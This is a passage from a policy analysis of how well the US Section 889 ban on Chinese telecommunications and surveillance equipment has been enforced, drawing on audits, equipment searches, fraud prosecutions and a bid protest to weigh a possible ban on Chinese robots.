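| Once a year | $3.1 million | $39.8 million |
| On every bid, at 38.9 million a year | $307 million | $11.4 billion |

Adding the ban on use multiplies the cost by 13 if firms answer once a year and by 37 if they answer on every bid. The number of firms and the hourly rate are the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from the time the council assumed a firm needs to answer. Moving from one answer a year to one per bid has a larger effect, raising the cost of the purchase ban about a hundredfold and that of the wider ban nearly three hundredfold. Requiring only one answer a year would therefore reduce paperwork costs more than leaving out the ban on use.

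Answering may take far less time for complete robots. A company may not know who made a router that its landlord installed ten years ago, but it probably knows whether it owns a humanoid robot. If a firm could answer the question about use in five minutes too, a yearly statement would add only $3.1 million to the cost of the purchase ban. But if the ban also covered machines with Chinese motors or sensors, a firm would need each machine's bill of materials, which lists its parts and their makers, and one hour would probably be too little.

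Like the council's, this calculation leaves out the cost of replacement. If 1 per cent of the 102,792 firms with federal contracts each had one prohibited robot and spent $20,000 replacing it, the total would be about $21 million, more than half the cost of the yearly statements. The share and the price are invented, but they show that replacement could add substantially to the total if warehouses and factories came to rely on Chinese robots before a ban on use began.

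### Whether the next ban can reuse the work

These figures may overstate the cost of a later ban. Contractors have already found out who makes their equipment, trained their buyers and added questions to their supplier forms, so a robot ban might require only one more question. The council's estimate partly supports this argument, because it treated reading the rule and training staff as one-time costs that only new firms would pay in later years. Those two items came to $960 million of the $12 billion. The June 2026 proposal would also make it easier to reuse existing compliance work, because it applies one standard of inquiry and one 72-hour reporting period to the telecommunications, drone and other bans.

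Comparing the forecast costs of Part B and a later ban cannot show how much work contractors saved by having complied with Section 889 first. In October 2023 the FAR Council issued a rule under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which lets the government order the exclusion or removal of risky products. GAO's review of the rule, *Department of Defense; General Services Administration; National Aeronautics and Space Administration* (2023), gives the council's estimate of the public cost as about $105 million a year, far below the $2.4 billion a year forecast for Part B. But the two estimates count different things. The 2023 rule's paperwork comes to 12,226 hours, which would be worth about $1.2 million at the Part B rate, or roughly 1 per cent of that rule's total, while statements and reports made up more than nine-tenths of the Part B total.

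In its paperwork justification for Part B, the council wrote that the review for Part A was "separate and distinct" because the requirements were very different. It was answering a standard question about duplication, and agencies have a reason to say there is none. Still, Parts A and B name the same five companies. If a firm's search for one part was of limited use for the other, it would help even less with a robot ban aimed at other manufacturers.

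Contractors that wrote purchasing procedures, training and supplier forms could reuse them for robots with small changes, but a list of routers and cameras would not cover robots or their parts. Some firms may not have a list, because a reasonable inquiry requires them only to search the records they have. Any list also goes out of date as firms buy equipment and manufacturers change hands. The council's 2026 estimate still works out at nearly two hours a year for each firm, six years after most would have done their first search.

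Contractors would thus save some of the cost of setting up a compliance system for a ban on complete robots, but they would have little equipment to search for anyway. Reusing a Section 889 inventory would help most under a ban on parts, where the search is hardest, but only for firms that had recorded who made the components inside their machines.

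## What audits and equipment searches found

Two sets of auditors have looked beyond contractors' self-certifications. The General Services Administration's independent inspector general examined what contractors were offering to federal buyers, and GAO examined what six large departments had installed. The inspectors general of the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments and of USAID do not appear to have published audits devoted to Section 889, so most of the public evidence on the ban's results comes from these two reviews.

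### Banned products in the government's catalogue

GSA negotiates long-term contracts with suppliers for the whole government under the Multiple Award Schedule programme. Each supplier publishes a price list and uploads its products to GSA's online shop, where any agency can order them. The programme offers nearly 64 million products and services, and agencies spent about $7 billion through it on telecommunications items between October 2018 and February 2022. *Multiple Award Schedule Contracts Offered Prohibited Items, Putting Customers at Risk* (2023), a report by GSA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), examines how well GSA kept banned products out of the programme.

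GSA relied mainly on contractors' self-certifications in SAM and on Prohibited Products Robomod, a keyword search of the online shop. The search flagged possible matches, and GSA's technology specialists decided whether the ban covered each one. If it did, GSA hid the item from the shop and modified the contract to remove it. The contractor then had 30 days to take the item off its own price list, which agencies can also buy from.

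GSA ran nine rounds of this search between November 2018 and February 2022, flagging 2,787 items on 131 contracts. The specialists judged that 32 of the items, on 23 contracts, were prohibited, or about one in 87. Some of the others were accessories that the law allows, such as plug-in modules that work only with a named company's equipment.

All 23 contractors had certified in SAM that they did not supply or use prohibited items. Michelle Westrup, who oversaw the audit, told Federal News Network that this was why her team judged self-certification insufficient.

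The auditors started from contracts on which GSA had already found a prohibited item, so the 23 cases don't show how often contractors in general make false statements. They would not include a contractor that disclosed an item GSA then kept out of the catalogue. The audit also covered a sixth company, Kaspersky, which Congress banned in a separate law. The statement in SAM concerns only Section 889 equipment, and firms report Kaspersky products under a different clause. A reseller whose only prohibited item was Kaspersky software could therefore have answered the SAM question truthfully, and the auditors do not give the number of such resellers. Even so, GSA got no warning from self-certification in any of the 23 cases.

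The auditors then checked the price lists of 34 contracts and found that four of them, or 12 per cent, still listed prohibited items. They had chosen contracts that there was already reason to suspect: 23 that GSA had already caught, three held by subsidiaries or affiliates of the named companies, three that sold products from a Dahua subsidiary mentioned in a news report, and five that came up when the auditors searched the shop for the named companies. The 12 per cent is therefore not an estimate for the programme as a whole.

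| Items on the price list | What GSA had already done | What happened to the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Software licences from a banned company | Issued removal modifications in December 2020 and January 2022 | Still there in July 2022; removed after the auditors reported it |
| 21 types of antivirus software | Issued three removal modifications between December 2020 and September 2021 | Still there until March 2023 |
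| Nine types of antivirus software | No earlier removal reported | Removed after the auditors reported it |
| Three modems | Hid them in the online shop in January 2022; issued a removal modification in September 2022 | Still there in late March 2023, when GSA cancelled the contract |

The auditors do not name the maker of the antivirus software, but Kaspersky, which Section 889 does not cover, is the only one of the six companies known for such software. The modems are therefore the only clear case of Section 889 equipment on the four lists, although the third contractor also had a Dahua video decoder in the online shop.

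### How banned items stayed on sale

Using GSA's own keywords and its list of hidden items, the auditors found 12 suspect products that the screening had missed. Two of them, the Dahua decoder and a ZTE adapter, had the company's name in the description. GSA had already hidden the other ten, but contractors had put them back on sale under slightly different part numbers. GSA's system recognises hidden products by an identification number. Changing the part number, manufacturer's name or unit of sale creates a new identification number, so the system treated the relisted products as new. A GSA official told the auditors it was unclear whether the contractors had changed the part numbers on purpose.

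The same official later said that only one of the two items from named companies was prohibited, and that only two of the ten relisted items still contained prohibited software. By GSA's account, the screening had missed three prohibited items rather than 12. Whichever count is right, a reseller could get past the screening by typing a part number differently.

Removal was slow even after GSA had identified an item. GSA hid one product on 4 February 2022 but did not issue the modification to remove it from the contract until 19 May. On another contract, the contractor was allowed 30 days to correct its price list but took 140. An official in charge of the screening said GSA had no process for checking whether contractors removed items when told to.

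Repeat offenders faced few consequences. GSA assigned analysts to explain the rules to 26 contractors that had repeatedly uploaded flagged items. Seventeen of them had offered only permitted accessories. Four contractors, apparently all among the nine with real violations, went on listing prohibited items afterwards. One of the four never replied to its analyst, who did not try again. In January 2022 GSA issued guidance that suggested a letter of concern for each offence and, at the fourth, notice that it would not renew the contract, but set no time limits. A GSA assistant commissioner told the auditors that compliance was solely the contractor's responsibility because it was a term of the contract.

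GSA also did not track which agencies had bought prohibited items, so it did not notify them. It knew of at least one such purchase after the ban began. The auditors thought others were likely, and that some agencies might be using the equipment without knowing it. The audit shows what was for sale in the catalogue, but not how many prohibited devices the government bought through it.

### What GSA changed afterwards

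The auditors recommended that GSA improve the keyword screening, remove items promptly, penalise repeat offenders more severely, have contractors notify and refund buyers, and act against products from the named companies' subsidiaries and affiliates. GSA agreed with all five recommendations. In *Made in China*, testimony to a House subcommittee, GSA's deputy inspector general Erickson (2024) reports that his office had accepted GSA's plan for carrying them out.

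By 31 March 2024 only the recommendation on keyword screening was still open, according to GSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2024). The next issue (2024), which covers the period to 30 September, no longer lists the audit among those with unfinished work. According to these records, GSA had completed all five recommendations within about 15 months.

Recommendations marked complete can later be reopened. The inspector general's office sometimes checks whether a fix has worked, as it did in September 2024 for a 2020 audit of security at child care centres in federal buildings. Recommendations from that audit were missing from the spring 2024 list of unfinished work but appeared on the autumn list. The autumn issue records four such follow-up reviews, none of them about prohibited telecommunications items. A later audit of the catalogue, covered by ExecutiveGov, suggests that screening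 still relies on poor data. The auditors asked GSA to correct inconsistent manufacturers' names and part numbers, and to check part numbers when it awards or modifies a contract.

GSA has also had trouble with a rule based on where a product is made. A 1979 trade law, separate from Section 889, generally limits agencies to products from the United States and designated countries, which do not include China. Erickson described how GSA's technology staff bought 150 Chinese-made videoconference cameras in 2022, 70 in March and 80 in October. The staff gave the contracting officer misleading research that left out comparable cameras she could lawfully have bought. GSA staff knew auditors were reviewing the first purchase when the second went ahead.

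In this case the staff knew the cameras were Chinese, but another agency using GSA's catalogue would not have known, because the listing gave Taiwan as the country of origin. GSA had the contractor remove the cameras in October 2022, after the auditors pointed out the error. The FCC's robot listing also depends on where a robot is produced. The FCC can question a manufacturer before it authorizes a device, whereas an agency that buys from a catalogue relies on the information the seller entered.

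### Six departments search for equipment

GAO chose the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury because each contains part of the US intelligence community. These departments probably have more reason and more means to look for Chinese equipment than most agencies, so their results may be better than the government average.

GAO relied on the departments' own searches. It asked each department what it had found since 2019, then requested a new search in September 2025. Each department scanned its network or searched its equipment records on a single day between September and December 2025, and GAO's staff reviewed screenshots of the settings and results.

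| Department | On its networks, 2019 to August 2025 | On its networks, late 2025 | Off its networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Cameras and recorders in a 2019 inventory; routers on Army and Navy networks | Three devices | More than 1,000 cameras and recorders in 2019; officials did not know whether they were still in use |
| Energy | Some equipment in 2019, since removed | One possible device | None reported |
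| Homeland Security | None | None | None reported |
| Justice | None | None | Phones bought under waivers |
| State | None | None | None reported |
| Treasury | None | None | Analogue cameras in one building |

Defense officials said they had blocked the three devices from outside access while the department worked to remove them. Energy officials thought their scan might have misidentified its one result and were checking. Homeland Security found no equipment from the companies it searched for, but it did find and remove their software, which GAO had not set out to count.

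### The four search methods and what they miss

The six departments used four methods between them. All six searched their hardware inventories (records of the equipment an agency owns) and scanned their networks.

| Method | Departments that used it | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory search | All six | Recorded equipment, by manufacturer | Equipment missing from the records or recorded under another maker's name |
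| Network scan | All six | Devices active on the network | Stand-alone devices, classified networks, phones that connect only now and then |
| Purchase record search | Homeland Security, Justice, Treasury | Purchases, whether or not the device is on a network | Often where the device is now |
| Physical inspection | Defense | Any device that staff can see | Sites that staff have no time to visit; makers the casing does not reveal |

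Federal security standards require inventories to record each device's manufacturer, so searching an inventory takes little effort. But the record usually gives the brand name, which may not be the company that made the device. A network scan can cover a whole department in a day without anyone inspecting equipment in person, but its reach depends on where the department has placed its sensors. Most of the six told GAO that their scans reached between 76 and 100 per cent of their network equipment. The Defense Department's scan in December 2025, which found the three devices, covered the perimeter of its network. The network has 45 separate areas behind that perimeter, each with its own commander or director. The department's cyber defence staff can check those areas through scans that the individual services and agencies run, which is how they found the Army and Navy routers.

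The two methods that every department used are poorly suited to finding surveillance cameras, because many cameras run on closed circuits. Purchase records and physical inspections can find them, but only four of the six departments used either method, and none used both. State and Energy used neither, so it is unsurprising that they reported no covered equipment that was not connected to their networks.

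Another weakness of these methods is that each relies on someone knowing who made the device. Treasury learned that it had covered cameras in its buildings only through a criminal investigation of a supplier that had sold them as its own. State officials told GAO that equipment they bought from resellers before Section 889 might contain covered parts, because resellers did not then have to disclose who made them. Even a careful look at the outside of a camera may not reveal who made its parts. The Intercept (2021) reported that the trade publication IPVM found a Huawei-made processor in a Honeywell camera by taking it apart.

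These limits matter more for a ban on operating equipment than for a ban on buying it. A department does not violate Section 889 by failing to find an old camera, but under the Senate's robot bill agencies would have to find their prohibited robots to stop using them. A humanoid is easier to notice than a camera above a car park, but a network scan would miss either one if it used its own wireless link. An inventory that lists an American brand would also not reveal a Chinese manufacturer.

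### The Pentagon's camera count of 2019

The Defense Department did a more thorough search in 2019, when its intelligence and security office asked every component to report the models, locations and numbers of covered cameras and recorders at its sites. In many cases, maintenance or logistics staff inspected the devices in person. Two weeks before Part A took effect, the department's inspector general had published *Audit of the DoD's Management of the Cybersecurity Risks* (2019), which dealt mainly with small purchases on government payment cards. The auditors found that the department had bought and used commercial technology with known security risks, as *DoD Spent Millions on Off-the-Shelf Tech With Known Security Risks* (2019) reported. The audit did not test compliance with Section 889, but it suggests that staff had been buying equipment without asking much about who made it.

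The components found more than 300 cameras and recorders from the five named companies on the department's network, and more than 1,000 others on stand-alone systems. Over 40 per cent of the networked devices were in secure spaces, such as rooms containing classified information, and the department rated these as high risk.

The intelligence and security office had also told components to report equipment from companies on its own list of the five firms' subsidiaries and affiliates, and from several manufacturers that had disclosed that at least one of their products or product lines was covered. Including this equipment raised the number of networked devices to about 1,500. A search for the five names alone would have found about one in five of them.

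The larger figure may be somewhat too high. Components reported every camera from a manufacturer that had disclosed a covered product, and some of those models may not have been banned. The true number of networked devices at the participating sites is therefore between 300 and 1,500. GAO does not give the wider count for stand-alone devices. If the ratio between the two counts was the same as for networked devices, there were about 5,000, but GAO's report does not confirm this.

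Only 17 of the department's 46 components took part, but nearly all of the other 29 were tenants in a participating component's buildings or relied on one for security. The intelligence and security office estimated that the 17 were responsible for more than three-quarters of the spaces where such equipment was likely to be. If the remaining spaces had cameras at the same rate, the total number of networked cameras would have been at most about 2,000.

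Knowing where the cameras were did not lead the department to remove them. Between March and May 2021, officials discussed how to deal with the networked devices but could not agree, and they took no further action at that time. The department has since turned to the Comply-to-Connect programme, which requires each component to identify every device on its network and check it against security standards. The deadline for full operation was 30 September 2026. In January 2025 the department's inspector general began reviewing how well the programme was working.

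### Tracing subsidiaries and affiliates

In late 2025, GAO asked the six departments to search only for the five named companies. It left out subsidiaries and affiliates because there was no authoritative public list of them, so the results could miss covered equipment from those firms. Among cameras counted in 2019, the five names accounted for one covered device in five. If that ratio held for all equipment in late 2025, Defense's three devices would imply about 15. The ratio may have changed since 2019 or differ for other equipment, but the total would still be small.

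Agencies have compiled lists of the banned companies' subsidiaries and affiliates for their own use. The Pentagon had one in 2019. GSA had a working list by February 2022, and GSA OIG refers to more than 400 known subsidiaries and affiliates. Until that month, GSA had looked only for products from the companies that Congress named, although the ban had covered their subsidiaries and affiliates since August 2019. One subsidiary sold about $87,000 of goods in fiscal year 2020 under a contract in GSA's telecommunications categories, which GSA did not cancel until March 2022. The auditors found that the goods could have been covered equipment but did not establish whether they were.

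In GAO's review, Homeland Security officials still described the lack of information on affiliates as an obstacle, four years after GSA had begun working from its list. Neither that list nor the Pentagon's is a public reference that other agencies could rely on. Under a robot ban that defines makers by their ties to a foreign government, agencies would first have to identify the parent companies, which Section 889 names.

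### Whether low counts mean the ban worked

In GAO's results, six departments with very large networks found at most four devices in total, and one of those may be an error. This suggests that the ban succeeded, but some equipment would have disappeared without a ban, and the searches would have missed some of what remained.

A Defense official told GAO that most of the stand-alone devices from 2019, including cameras, had probably been replaced by 2025. The department usually replaces such equipment when its warranty ends, and many of the devices were outdoors, where they last about five years. The official inferred this from normal practice, and nobody had gone back to check. If the inference is right, the department would have replaced the devices even without Section 889.

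Ordinary replacement explains why the old devices were removed, but not why agencies didn't buy similar ones. An agency that replaced a worn-out Hikvision camera in 2023 could not lawfully buy another. The low count for the named companies in 2025 is therefore some evidence that agencies stopped buying their products, at least openly. It cannot show how much of the change was due to Section 889, because other pressures also discouraged these purchases, including the FCC's listing of the same companies in 2021.

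Defense found 300 networked devices in 2019 and three in 2025, but the two searches were too different to show that 99 per cent had gone. In 2019 staff reported cameras and recorders site by site, often after looking at them. In 2025 the department scanned the edge of its network for any device from the five companies. The number probably fell, but the size of the fall is unknown.

Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury, the other departments, reported nothing on their networks in any search since 2019, so their results show no decline that the ban could have caused. Either they had almost no such equipment before the ban, or their searches missed it. The Treasury's experience with the relabelled cameras shows that searches can miss equipment. State's searches may also have missed some. The Intercept reported that a vendor asked IPVM in 2021 for help supplying four Hikvision cameras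 for the US embassy in Venezuela, but it did not establish whether anyone installed them.

A scan can detect a router on a main office network, and agencies now look for such devices continuously. Five of the six departments told GAO that they use tools to spot a prohibited device as it tries to connect. There is therefore fairly good evidence that few devices with a Huawei or Hikvision label remain on these departments' main networks. The evidence is weak for stand-alone cameras, and weaker still for devices that carry another company's label.

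Defense could run a more informative test by repeating its 2019 inventory with the same instructions, including the affiliates and the manufacturers that disclosed covered products. Recording when each device was bought would also help separate legal purchases, such as a camera bought in 2017, from violations, such as one bought in 2022. GAO gives no purchase dates for Defense's three devices. An agency could also open a random sample of cameras from other brands and identify who made the parts inside.

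GSA's auditors examined what contractors sold, and GAO examined what agencies owned. Neither tested Part B by visiting contractors' own offices and warehouses to compare the routers and cameras there with the contractors' statements in SAM.

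## Purchase records, rebranded products and court cases

Purchase orders and court files show what buyers and sellers did without relying on agencies to search their own equipment. The largest published study of such records covers state and local governments, which Section 889 mostly does not restrict. The evidence on federal purchases consists of a few press investigations, some fraud prosecutions and a bid protest.

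### What state and local governments bought

*Banned in D.C.* (Corrigan, Fontanez and Kratsios, 2022), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, counts state and local government purchases of equipment and services from the five named companies. It uses records from 2015 to 2021 collected by GovSpend, a company that gathers data on public purchasing. At least 1,681 state and local bodies made 5,680 purchases in that period, worth about $45.2 million.

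| Type of buyer | Buyers | Purchases | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public schools | 938 | 3,693 | $20.3 million |
| State universities and colleges | 161 | 590 | $17.2 million |
| Local governments | 482 | 1,171 | $6.4 million |
| State agencies, utilities, hospitals, transit and courts | 100 | 226 | $1.2 million |

About half of the buyers appear only once. Nine buyers, eight of them in public education, made more than a third of all the purchases. One university in Michigan spent $15.1 million on Huawei mobile network equipment and support, a third of the total. Most of the other purchases were small batches of cameras, radios and phones.

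Price probably explains much of this. A basic Hikvision dome camera cost about $90, less than half the price of similar cameras from Canadian, Japanese and South Korean companies. Corrigan (2024) testified to a congressional commission on China that state and local governments short of money often cannot afford the alternatives.

The count is probably too low, because GovSpend does not cover every state and local body, and the public documents it collects sometimes omit or misdescribe what a buyer ordered. Nearly all the purchases went through distributors, so a Dahua camera sold under a distributor's own brand would be easy to miss. Corrigan told the news site Nextgov that 1,681 was likely "a lowball estimate", according to Route Fifty's *Public Entities in Nearly Every State Use Federally-Banned Foreign Tech, Report Says* (2022). Schools may also be overrepresented, because buyers with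 more security expertise may publish less about their equipment. The records also do not show which devices are still in use.

The number of purchases fell after Congress passed Section 889 in August 2018, although most of these buyers could still legally purchase the equipment. Warnings from federal officials may have discouraged some of them. Federal agencies heard the same warnings, so some of the decline in their purchases might have happened without a ban.

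### Which of these purchases the law reaches

Parts A and B apply to federal agencies and their contractors. A city that buys Hikvision cameras with its own tax revenue violates neither part, unless it also holds a federal contract. Axios' *Colorado state and local governments buying banned Chinese tech* (2022) reported that state and local bodies in Colorado spent $202,000 on Chinese technology in 31 transactions, and noted that the federal bans do not apply to state agencies.

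Section 889 separately bans spending federal grants and loans on covered equipment, and this ban applies to some of these buyers. A school district may not use a federal grant to buy a Dahua recorder, but it may buy the same recorder with local money and may keep the ones it already has. Corrigan and colleagues classify the purchases by state, year and type of buyer, not by source of funds, so it is impossible to tell from their figures how many broke the grant rule. The rule took effect on 13 August 2020, so only purchases in the last 16 months or so of their seven-year period could have broken it.

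Since 2020 a separate law has also barred recipients of FCC subsidies from spending that money on equipment on the Covered List.

By October 2022 five states had their own restrictions. Louisiana, Vermont and Florida restricted the equipment, whoever sold it, while Texas and Georgia restricted which companies could hold state contracts. Under the Texas law, a state agency could not buy a camera for critical infrastructure from Hikvision, but it could buy the same camera from a local dealer. Nearly all the recorded purchases went through dealers, so a ban of this kind would have stopped very few of them. The Senate's robot bill defines a banned robot by its manufacturer or assembler, so it would also cover robots sold through dealers.

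Vermont was the only state with no recorded purchases. In February 2019 it ordered its agencies to begin phasing out the equipment within 90 days, but the lack of purchases is weak evidence that the order worked, because the records show none in the four years before it either.

### Covered cameras under other names

Rebranding, or white-labelling, means selling one company's product under another company's name. It is common and usually legal. Corrigan and colleagues note that Dahua sold cameras under its own name, through subsidiaries such as the Canadian company Lorex, and to dozens of other firms that put their own brands on them. Part A covers all these cameras when they are for one of the security purposes listed in the law. A reseller may not know that, and could state in good faith that it supplies no covered equipment.

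Journalists and trade publications have found that the Army, the Air Force and the Drug Enforcement Administration bought covered equipment after the law took effect. Some of the orders reportedly went through GSA Advantage, the online shop whose screening GSA's auditors later criticised. Corrigan and colleagues summarise these investigations and note that the government had not disclosed the purchases itself. They give no dates, quantities or prices, so the investigations as summarised show that violations occurred but not how many. They also do not say whether the equipment was sold under its maker's name or another brand.

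Prosecutors have documented deliberate relabelling in more detail. GSA OIG (2023) describes how 2M Solutions, a Texas company, bought cameras, video recorders and other electronics from Chinese manufacturers, replaced the labels with ones naming its own factory, and sold the goods to several agencies as American-made. In May 2023 a court sentenced the owner, Suhiab Allababidi, to four years in prison and fined the company $1 million. The two also had to pay $1.15 million in restitution. The contracts were subject to the Buy American Act, an older law that favours domestic goods, and GSA OIG does not mention Section 889 or name the manufacturers.

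### The Aventura case

Aventura Technologies, a security equipment company in Commack, New York, ran a larger scheme of the same kind. It sold surveillance cameras, body cameras and automated turnstiles to the armed forces, civilian agencies and private customers. It told them that it made the products in New York, but it had imported goods since at least 2006, mostly from China. According to the IRS's *Aventura Technologies, Inc. pleads guilty to wire fraud and illegal importation* (2024), the company had more than $112 million in sales between 2008 and November 2019, including over $20 million in federal contracts. Newsday gives $88 million for 2010 to 2019, and the shorter period probably explains part of the difference.

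Some cameras left the factory in China already marked with Aventura's logo, an American flag and the words "Made in USA". Jack Cabasso, who ran the company, also wanted the manufacturers' names removed from places where few customers would look. In November 2018 he complained to one supplier that its initials were on its circuit boards, and an employee there agreed to remove them. A month later Aventura's executives asked another supplier to remove its name from the data that a video server sent to users' computers. Visitors to Aventura's headquarters saw a fake laboratory, and a photograph of the company's "assembly line" on its website came from a trade magazine article about a factory in Hangzhou.

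In November 2016, while Cabasso was buying from the company that owned that factory, he wrote to GSA accusing 12 competing contractors of selling that manufacturer's products to the government. He called the matter a big problem.

An anonymous tip in 2017 preceded the investigation, according to Federal Times' *This New York based company was just caught allegedly selling Chinese made* (2019). In August 2018 an Air Force member noticed Chinese characters on the screen of one of 25 body cameras Aventura had supplied. A specialist examined the camera's built-in software and found the logos of the Air Force, China's Ministry of Public Security and a Chinese manufacturer. Someone had saved all three logos on a computer set to a Chinese time zone, so the factory probably knew who the customer was.

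Customs officers then began opening Aventura's incoming shipments and secretly marking the contents. In April 2019 they marked a night-vision camera that matched a $13,500 Navy order, and two weeks later it arrived at a submarine base in Connecticut. They had also marked turnstiles that the Department of Energy had ordered for about $156,000 for a site in Tennessee. The crates arrived there with the Chinese shipping labels peeled off, leaving traces of glue.

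Prosecutors charged the company and seven people in November 2019. Jack Cabasso and his wife Frances pleaded guilty in December 2023, and the other five defendants also pleaded guilty. The company pleaded guilty in March 2024 to conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud and to illegal importation. It agreed to dissolve and to forfeit more than $3 million in assets, including its headquarters and a share in a yacht. The company had falsely presented Frances Cabasso as its head to win contracts reserved for women-owned businesses. She received two years of supervised release in October 2024. The Justice Department's case page for victims, *United States v. Jack Cabasso*, lists 21 January 2025 as the sentencing date for Jack Cabasso and the company. He faced up to 20 years in prison.

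Prosecutors charged Aventura with fraud and smuggling, though the case often comes up in discussions of Section 889. The sales to the Air Force, the Navy and the Department of Energy all came before Part A took effect on 13 August 2019. Prosecutors did not name the Chinese manufacturers, so the published record does not show that Aventura sold covered equipment, although Hikvision and Dahua are both based in Hangzhou.

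The Aventura case is evidence of how long relabelling can go unnoticed. The company imported Chinese goods for 13 years before anyone charged it, and it held a GSA contract for much of that time. Ten federal investigative bodies joined the announcement of the guilty plea, a large effort for a company with about $2 million a year in federal sales. One was the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, so Aventura may be the supplier whose relabelled cameras the Treasury later found in its buildings.

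### Liability for a false statement

A contractor that lies about covered equipment can face prosecution for fraud, exclusion from federal contracts, or a civil suit under the False Claims Act, where it can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. The Act requires that the firm acted knowingly, which includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but not an honest mistake. A firm that searched its records carefully and missed a rebranded camera would therefore have a good defence. A firm whose records never listed the makers of its equipment would probably have one too, because the "reasonable inquiry" is limited to information it already has.

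Contractors must also report credible evidence of their own false claims to the agency's inspector general. If a senior manager knowingly fails to do so, the government can suspend or debar the firm, which then cannot win new contracts.

The government has used the False Claims Act for closely related breaches. Omni Business Systems paid $80,944 in June 2023 to settle allegations that it had misstated the origin of more than a dozen toner products. Verizon paid more than $4 million that year, and MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in 2025, over failures to meet cybersecurity requirements in their contracts. The Act would also allow a similar case over a false Section 889 statement.

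Section 889 cases are hard to find. GSA OIG described 12 civil settlements and judgments in its reports for April to September 2023 and October 2024 to March 2025, and none concerned Section 889. Contractors made five new disclosures in each period, on matters such as overcharging and country of origin, and none of the descriptions mentions covered equipment. GSA OIG also listed 22 suspension and debarment actions in the later report, but did not give the grounds for most of them. The two reports cover one inspector general's office and one year in total, so they do not rule out Section 889 settlements elsewhere. But auditors had found prohibited items in GSA's catalogue on the contracts of 23 firms, all of which had certified that they sold none, so such cases would be likely to start with GSA's inspector general.

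### The Lenovo protest

GAO audits agencies and also decides protests from losing bidders over contract awards. In 2022 the Department of Veterans Affairs ordered personal computers from two suppliers. One offered Dell machines for about $419 million, and the other, AATD, offered machines from the Chinese company Lenovo for about $423 million. V3Gate, which had offered Hewlett-Packard computers for about $451 million, protested, arguing that Lenovo's ties to the Chinese government made its computers covered equipment and that the department should have investigated.

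GAO rejected the protest on 4 January 2023. According to GAO's *Sierra7, Inc.; V3Gate, LLC* (2023), AATD had stated that it neither supplied nor used covered equipment. An agency may rely on such a statement unless it has contrary information before the award. V3Gate cited warnings about Lenovo products in a 2019 report by the Pentagon's inspector general and in 2015 cybersecurity alerts, but GAO found no evidence that the contracting officer knew or should have known of them. The officer also did not have to ask the Pentagon whether it considered Lenovo connected to the Chinese government.

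V3Gate's case was weak on the facts, because Congress had not named Lenovo and V3Gate did not claim that the company was on any exclusion list. A protest over a rebranded Dahua camera would raise a harder question, but GAO would probably start from the same principle, which it had applied for decades to bidders' statements about American-made goods and company size.

The decision leaves competitors with little opportunity to challenge a bidder's statement. Washington Technology's *Are agencies doing enough to enforce Section 889?* calls the case one of the few protests to involve the law. It quotes contracts lawyer Lucas Hanback, who wrote that a protester will now need to find something in the winning proposal that contradicts the bidder's statement. GAO's wording is somewhat broader, since any information the agency held before the award could count. But a competitor usually learns what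 the winner offered only after the award.

According to the article, GAO might have been wrong, because checking claims is part of evaluating bids. That is a fair criticism of the policy, but the FAR lets contracting officers accept the bidder's answer, so stricter checking would require a change to the rule. If Congress bans federal purchases of Chinese robots and the FAR Council uses the same kind of bidder statement, agencies could also accept a robot supplier's word.

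### Wide compliance or little checking

The small number of known cases could mean that nearly everyone complies or that hardly anyone checks. Looking at how those cases came to light helps to tell which is more likely.

| Case | How it came to light | Breach of Section 889 |
|---|---|---|
| Army, Air Force and Drug Enforcement Administration purchases | Journalists and trade publications | Yes, according to Corrigan and colleagues |
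| Prohibited items on 23 GSA contracts | GSA's keyword search | At least one; the total includes Kaspersky software |
| Aventura | Anonymous tip, then Chinese characters on a camera | Not charged |
| GSA's 150 videoconference cameras | Employee's complaint, according to Government Executive (2024) | No; the cameras broke a trade law |

Only GSA's search was a routine check, and it looked for names in product descriptions, so it could not find a rebranded camera. The other cases came to light because someone noticed or decided to speak up. Corrigan and colleagues argue that inspecting every contractor's equipment would take "a staggering level of resources", and that even contractors acting in good faith might unknowingly break the rule.

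Compliance is the more likely explanation for the lack of cases involving products sold openly under a named company's brand. A seller has little to gain from offering an agency a camera marked "Hikvision" when a keyword search or a curious official could expose it. Six departments also found at most four covered devices on their networks in late 2025. For rebranded products and the equipment in contractors' own offices, the lack of cases is very weak evidence of compliance because almost nobody has looked.

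Some cases may also be missing because they take years to finish or become public. Four years passed between the charges against Aventura and the Cabassos' guilty pleas. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act, and courts keep those suits sealed, sometimes for years, while the government decides whether to join. A suit over a false statement made in 2022 could still be sealed.

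Inspecting a random sample of contractors would give the clearest answer. Inspectors could visit 300 firms that had answered "does not", list every router and camera, open some of the devices, and compare the results with the firms' statements. If they found no covered equipment, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such firms had any that the inspection could detect. The FAR Council expected 5 per cent of contract winners to report a discovery. If the same share of the inspected firms had detectable equipment, inspectors would find it at about 15 of them.

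Cheaper tests could use existing records. The council's estimate implied that contractors would file about 25,700 reports of covered equipment a year. If agencies published the number they received, researchers could check that estimate, although a low count could again mean either few violations or little searching. GovSpend also tracks federal purchasing, so a researcher could repeat the CSET search on federal orders before and after August 2019 and compare the trend with that of state and local buyers.

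Customs data could help detect rebranded products. Aventura received 1,550 shipments from abroad between 2010 and 2019, 960 of them from China, according to ClearanceJobs' *Government contractor claimed goods were made in USA* (2019). During those years it told GSA that it manufactured in New York. Matching import records against suppliers' claims of origin would have flagged the company without a tip, and would flag others like it. It would not catch a reseller that bought its cameras from an American importer, or one that admitted the cameras were Chinese but concealed which company had made them.

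## How later bans on drones, routers and parts have gone

Congress and the FCC have since written bans on drones, routers, chips and lidar sensors. Section 889's contract rules came late, officials granted waivers, few people checked suppliers' statements, and agencies could keep the equipment they already had. The newer bans show which of these problems recur.

### Federal purchases of Chinese drones

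The American Security Drone Act bars federal agencies from buying drones made or assembled by companies that are based in China or that appear on certain government lists. Congress passed it as part of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2024, and the purchase ban took effect when President Biden signed it on 22 December 2023. The FAR Council published the contract rule on 12 November 2024, as another interim rule that took effect at once. The council had a year's notice for Part A and published that rule on the last day, but it had no notice for the drone ban, which was in force for 326 days before the FAR contained a clause for it.

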